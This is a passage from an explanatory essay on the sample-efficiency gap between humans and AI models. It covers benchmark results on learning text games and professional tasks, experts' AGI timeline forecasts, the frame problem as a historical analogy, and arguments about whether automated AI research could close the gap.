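*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 20 text games whose rules defy common sense. In one game, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Players had five attempts at each game, except the hardest, which allowed ten. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. The learning slope in the table is the average number of points a player's score rose from one attempt to the next.

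| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Top three students | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
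| Claude Opus 5, full record in prompt | 60.9 | 48.2 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 5, nothing kept | 53.4 | 36.6 | −1.08 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are coding harnesses that let a model consult its past attempts and run calculations. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students beat every model, but they chose those students separately for each game by their best scores, an advantage the models did not have. Even so, Opus 5, Qwen and Astra all improved faster than the top five students, who were roughly the best fifth of players. These three models therefore seem to learn at least as quickly as most of the students, provided that a harness keeps a record of their attempts.

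The students explored more than the models. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the students' successive attempts differed more from each other. After a worse attempt, the top three students set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same. To see whether the models had learned the rules, the researchers compared these games with versions in which nothing changed. The changes lowered Claude Sonnet 5's slope from 4.90 to 2.23, but Opus 5's only from 4.10 to 3.51. Opus 5 applied what it had learned about one boss to the next, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each boss again.

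Other experiments favour people more clearly. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with four systems designed to learn from experience, using Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a puzzle about trapping a cat. People had to play at least 11 times. By the end, all 12 people who played Four in a Row chose the best column more often, and all nine who played the cat puzzle were better at closing escape routes. The systems played 128 games, but their improvements came and went.

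In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups played five games in a row. Human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when they got feedback about which direction to move in, and 0.57 fewer when they got numerical feedback. Groups of language models improved less, and the result depended heavily on the model.

Tests of professional work are harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments. It passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks and completed all five in 23%. One failure ends the task and every later assignment counts as failed, so this decline doesn't measure forgetting. The system passed the fourth assignment in 85% of the tasks where it got that far. A second run with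 the memory wiped before each task would show how much experience from earlier tasks helped, but the researchers haven't reported one.

### Are notes enough?

For many practical purposes, a model that reads its own records has kept what it learned. Opus 5 got slightly worse over repeated games when nothing carried over between them, and improved quickly when a good harness kept its history. Unlike human memory, a written record doesn't fade. A person can also read and correct it, and a thousand copies of the model can use it at once.

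The main objection is that some skills are hard to write down. The systems that Guo and colleagues tested often wrote sensible advice, such as keeping more moves available in Othello, and then chose moves that didn't follow it. Some also made basic errors, such as wrongly predicting where a piece would land, and better notes wouldn't fix either problem. Reading a chess master's advice doesn't make a person a master either, but with practice people eventually apply it without looking it up.

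Notes can also preserve mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, one system wrote a rule in its notes against trying many others, including one that would have worked. Keeping the original record would let a model check such a rule later, but rereading long records takes a lot of compute. A model that reads 100,000 tokens of notes at the start of each of 1,000 sessions processes 100 million tokens in total.

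Notes and records therefore seem good enough for facts, rules and procedures that a model needs over days or weeks. They are much less convincing as a replacement for years of experience. Asawa and colleagues' tasks had tens of problems each, far fewer than an employee meets in a year. A fairer test would be to give a model and a new employee the same work for several months, then compare how well each handles a new problem, first without looking anything up and then with their notes.

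## What the gap implies for forecasts of AI progress

A new employee gets better at a job over several months without anyone preparing training data for it. Some forecasters think AI won't reach human level until it can learn like this, and they don't expect that soon. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human-level AI has to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.
2. Current methods learn much less efficiently than that.
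3. Nobody knows a method that would close the gap.

They conclude that we should doubt forecasts of human-level AI within a few years. This follows only if we add a fourth premise, that finding the missing method will take a long time.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "human-level" means. It is true by definition if AGI means what the ARC Prize Foundation means by it, a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. If AGI means a system that can automate most economically valuable work, the premise could be false, because developers might add the necessary skills one at a time. So someone can accept the whole argument and still expect AI to take over a lot of work soon.

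### Who rejects which premise

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, accepts all four. Bouchard lists six problems that researchers must solve before AGI is possible: data efficiency, generalisation, continual learning, reliability, learning from video, and planning tasks that contain smaller tasks. Bouchard thinks researchers are very unlikely to solve them all within five to ten years, and sees no way to tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away. In Bouchard's view, extrapolation doesn't help because the answer depends on which trend we extend. Overall progress in AI suggests that AGI will come soon, while progress on the six problems suggests a wait of centuries.

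Bouchard's claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six is now too strong. Bouchard illustrates poor generalisation with DeepMind's MuZero, which could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, using a harness that preserved its reasoning, learned 55 unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people did. But Astra's weights did not change as it played, so the result is much weaker evidence about continual learning.

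Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works on the problem at his own company, also accepts the first three premises. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He thinks current methods will keep improving and earn a lot of money, but will level off before they produce a learner like the second student.

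Sutskever believes people have a better way of learning than language models, and not just better priors, because they learn mathematics and programming well even though evolution had no time to prepare them for either. This is some evidence, but both subjects may draw on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning. He says he has ideas about the principle that models lack but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

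Byrnes accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth. He thinks the brain's cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers could discover at any time. Once an early version did anything impressive, he expects it would take at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. He thinks the world might get less than two years' warning. He notes that language models went from obscurity in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

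Byrnes argued in 2025 that the algorithm could be simple even though nobody had found it. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, but which might still have an elegant proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct. Claude's role in the proof fits poorly with Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain research tools in the same class as search engines and programming libraries.

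The essayist who attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons rejects at least the strong form of the second premise and most of the third, because known methods might close the rest of the gap. The essayist also doubts the first premise. A system that needed 100 times as much data as a person could still automate jobs quickly, because each additional copy would need only the computing power to run it.

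Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, but he doesn't think the gap puts AGI far away. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five because reasoning models had begun to adapt to new tasks. No model had done well on ARC-AGI-2 at that point.

| Forecaster | Stated in | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
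| Patel | 2025 | AI that learns office work on the job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Sutskever | 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Superintelligence from a new kind of algorithm | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Bouchard | 2025 | AGI | Very unlikely before 2030 to 2035, then unknown |

All five think the gap is real, yet their estimates range from a few years to possibly more than a century, so knowing the size of the gap evidently does little to help predict the date. The date depends much more on how long it takes to find an unknown method, and there is little evidence about that. Past breakthroughs took little computing power to test. Sutskever recalls that the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind language models,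 used more than 64. New methods can also spread fast. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training frontier models within about a year.

### The frame problem

Forecasters have missed an obstacle of this kind before. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. At the time, many researchers hoped to build intelligence from logic by giving a machine statements about the world and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Four years later, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this plan, which they called the frame problem.

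Suppose a machine stores the facts that a block is red and a door is open, along with a rule that painting the block blue makes it blue. After the painting, the machine can prove that the block is blue but not that the door is still open, because no rule covers how painting affects doors. A programmer can add a statement that painting doesn't affect doors, but may need a similar statement for nearly every pair of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could mean almost 100,000 statements.

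An obvious remedy is to have the machine assume that everything stays the same unless it has a reason to think otherwise, but Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in the 1980s that this can fail. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a man. The machine should conclude that the man dies, but it could also conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each outcome involves one unexpected change, so the assumption doesn't favor the correct one.

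In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a compact solution for many formal cases, with one rule for each property. For example, the door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action didn't close it. This replaces the 100,000 statements with about 1,000 rules. Someone still has to list everything that could open or close a door, which is easy in a small formal world but practically impossible in a real building.

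The sample efficiency gap resembles the frame problem: something people do easily is hard for machines, and impressive demonstrations can hide the difficulty. Someone who watches a program reason well about a few blocks can't tell how many rules it would need for a house. Similarly, a model's skill at a job doesn't show how many examples it needed to learn it.

The comparison fails where it matters most for forecasts, because today's forecasters know about the gap and can allow for it, whereas Simon made his prediction before anyone had described the frame problem. Researchers also measure the gap, for example by counting tokens or actions, and investors fund work to close it. Sutskever's company alone had raised $3 billion by November 2025.

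However, knowing about a problem doesn't mean its solution is close. Reiter's rules came 22 years after McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem. Language models now answer most everyday questions about what an action leaves unchanged, which they learned to do from enormous amounts of text rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers therefore got around much of the frame problem without solving it in logic. They could get around poor sample efficiency in a similar way if developers can supply enough data for most of the skills people want.

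### When inefficient training pays

Patel thinks this will work for a large share of office work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who had to read every public project on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time. A company would happily train a model this way, because copies of it can work on millions of projects. The relevant cost is:

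Cost per use = training cost / number of uses + cost of running the model once

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on experts, practice tasks and computing power to teach a model one skill.

| Number of uses | Training cost per use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $100 |
| 1 billion | $0.10 |

If a person charges $50 for the task and the model costs $1 to run, the developer saves $49 on each use and recovers the training cost after about 2 million uses. A task as common as drafting a standard contract could easily reach that number, unlike operating the one machine of its kind in a particular factory.

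If the model became 100 times as sample-efficient and the training cost fell in proportion, to $1 million, the developer would break even after about 20,000 uses. For a skill with a billion uses, the improvement would save less than ten cents per use, which hardly matters. But a skill with 100,000 uses, which was far too expensive to teach before, would now pay for itself. Better sample efficiency would therefore help most with rarely used skills.

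Skills that change are also expensive, because the developer has to pay for some of the training again. If a tax rule lasts one year, the developer has only one year of use in which to recover the cost of training a model on it. In-context learning avoids much of this cost when someone can write the new rule down, but models still don't apply long sets of written rules reliably.

Patel believes many jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from the training data every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026. Even if demand does rise, it will be hard to say why, because part of his reasoning is that AI makes engineers' work more valuable, which could raise demand regardless of how well models learn.

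Paying for more data doesn't always give a model the skill either. Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. At $30 an hour, a million hours of demonstrations would cost $30 million, which a large company can afford. Robotics therefore seems to be limited more by what models learn from the data than by its price.

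### Can inefficient learners fix the inefficiency?

AI research is a skill that AI companies would use constantly, so they can justify training models for it very inefficiently. According to Patel, the companies plan to automate their own research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether this will work. If it does, the third premise of the obstacle argument could be true today but false soon afterwards.

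Using AI to invent AGI requires only a system that is good at one kind of research, not AGI at the start. Bouchard calls the idea of AGI inventing itself impossible because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things, but people have already built systems that make discoveries in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies.

Mathematics suits models because a computer can check a proof, and a computer can also check some research on sample efficiency. It can score how well a model predicts new text after training on a fixed number of tokens, so an AI researcher could try thousands of methods and learn from the results. But success on a small scale can mislead. The benefit of cellular automata, for example, disappeared once models trained on more text. Testing an idea at the scale of a frontier model takes much more time and money.

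The most detailed case for automated research is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It starts from the point at which a company's AIs alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. The AIs would still learn less efficiently than people, but they would make up for it by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. Together, the people and the AIs might make progress ten times as fast as the people alone, and eventually find a much more efficient learning algorithm.

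That algorithm would then have to work outside the data centre. Forethought expects it to, because learning algorithms carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm can master either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. With an efficient enough algorithm, a company would need only as many examples of each job as a person does, and Forethought thinks it could collect them in a few months.

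Forethought also describes a problem it calls the paradigm tax. Models learn today's methods from millions of articles, discussions and programs that people have written. No such material exists for a method an AI has just invented, so the AI might understand it poorly and fall behind human researchers again. The AI could write its own varied examples and train on them, which is roughly what helped O'Neill and colleagues' model use new facts, but this takes time and computation.

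Forethought argues that such delays would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each is still quicker than the last. But if the multiplier grows from 1.5 to 2.25 and then 3.4, each advance takes 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought expects the multiplier to stay about the same because every new method starts without a body of writing about it, but nobody has measured whether it does.

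Computing power may be a bigger obstacle. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and their output grows in proportion to software efficiency, then:

Time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^((1 − r)/r)

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. With r = 0.75, each takes 26% more, so progress slows. Forethought acknowledges that r could fall by half if many improvements work only in larger training runs, and that this might stop the acceleration. It treats this as a shortage of computing power, not data. The two are hard to separate for sample efficiency, because the methods that have saved the most data so far, such as training on the same text hundreds of times, use much more computation.

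The argument also depends on the assumption that AI will match human researchers. Forethought considers it plausible that a shortage of data will delay this, since there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. AI might therefore need human-like learning earlier than the companies' plan allows.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* objects to the last step of the plan. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Sample efficiency wouldn't help where the data doesn't exist, so AI would have to learn through slow and expensive use in the real world.

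An efficient learner could generate the missing data by doing the job, as people do. Sutskever imagines superintelligence this way, as an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn a profession. This narrows the disagreement between the two sides to speed. Thousands of copies of such a learner could work in different hospitals and pool what they learned, but none could find out in a week whether a treatment works over five years.

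Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the new methods to arrive quickly, partly because people show that efficient learning is possible. The human brain shows that a solution exists, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone will find it. Neuroscientists have long studied brains and still disagree about what the layers of the cortex do.

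### How forecasting models treat data

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that made data requirements explicit. One of its reference points, the lifetime anchor, is the amount of computation a brain performs while growing up. At roughly 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), the total is 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, or 20 times as many. If the brain estimate is about right, companies have had enough computing power for a human-like learner since 2022 but lack the algorithm.

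Cotra gave more weight to estimates that assume a machine learns as neural networks do:

Training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

The number of samples grows with the size of the network. Cotra calls the seconds per sample the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the system needs to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. A second or so may be enough for predicting the next word, but a system learning to run a company might need a year, which would multiply the computation by about 30 million. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the effective horizon length, which nobody knows how to measure for most jobs.

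More recent forecasts focus on how much AI can speed up AI research. The AI Futures Model, for example, includes research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. Its designers had very little evidence about how strongly taste affects progress.

Sample efficiency may matter a great deal in AI research. The most informative training experiments can cost millions of dollars, so even an experienced researcher sees only a limited number of them and has to learn a lot from each. An AI may be able to improve its judgement by running thousands of small experiments instead, but we don't yet know how well judgement learned on small models carries over to large ones.
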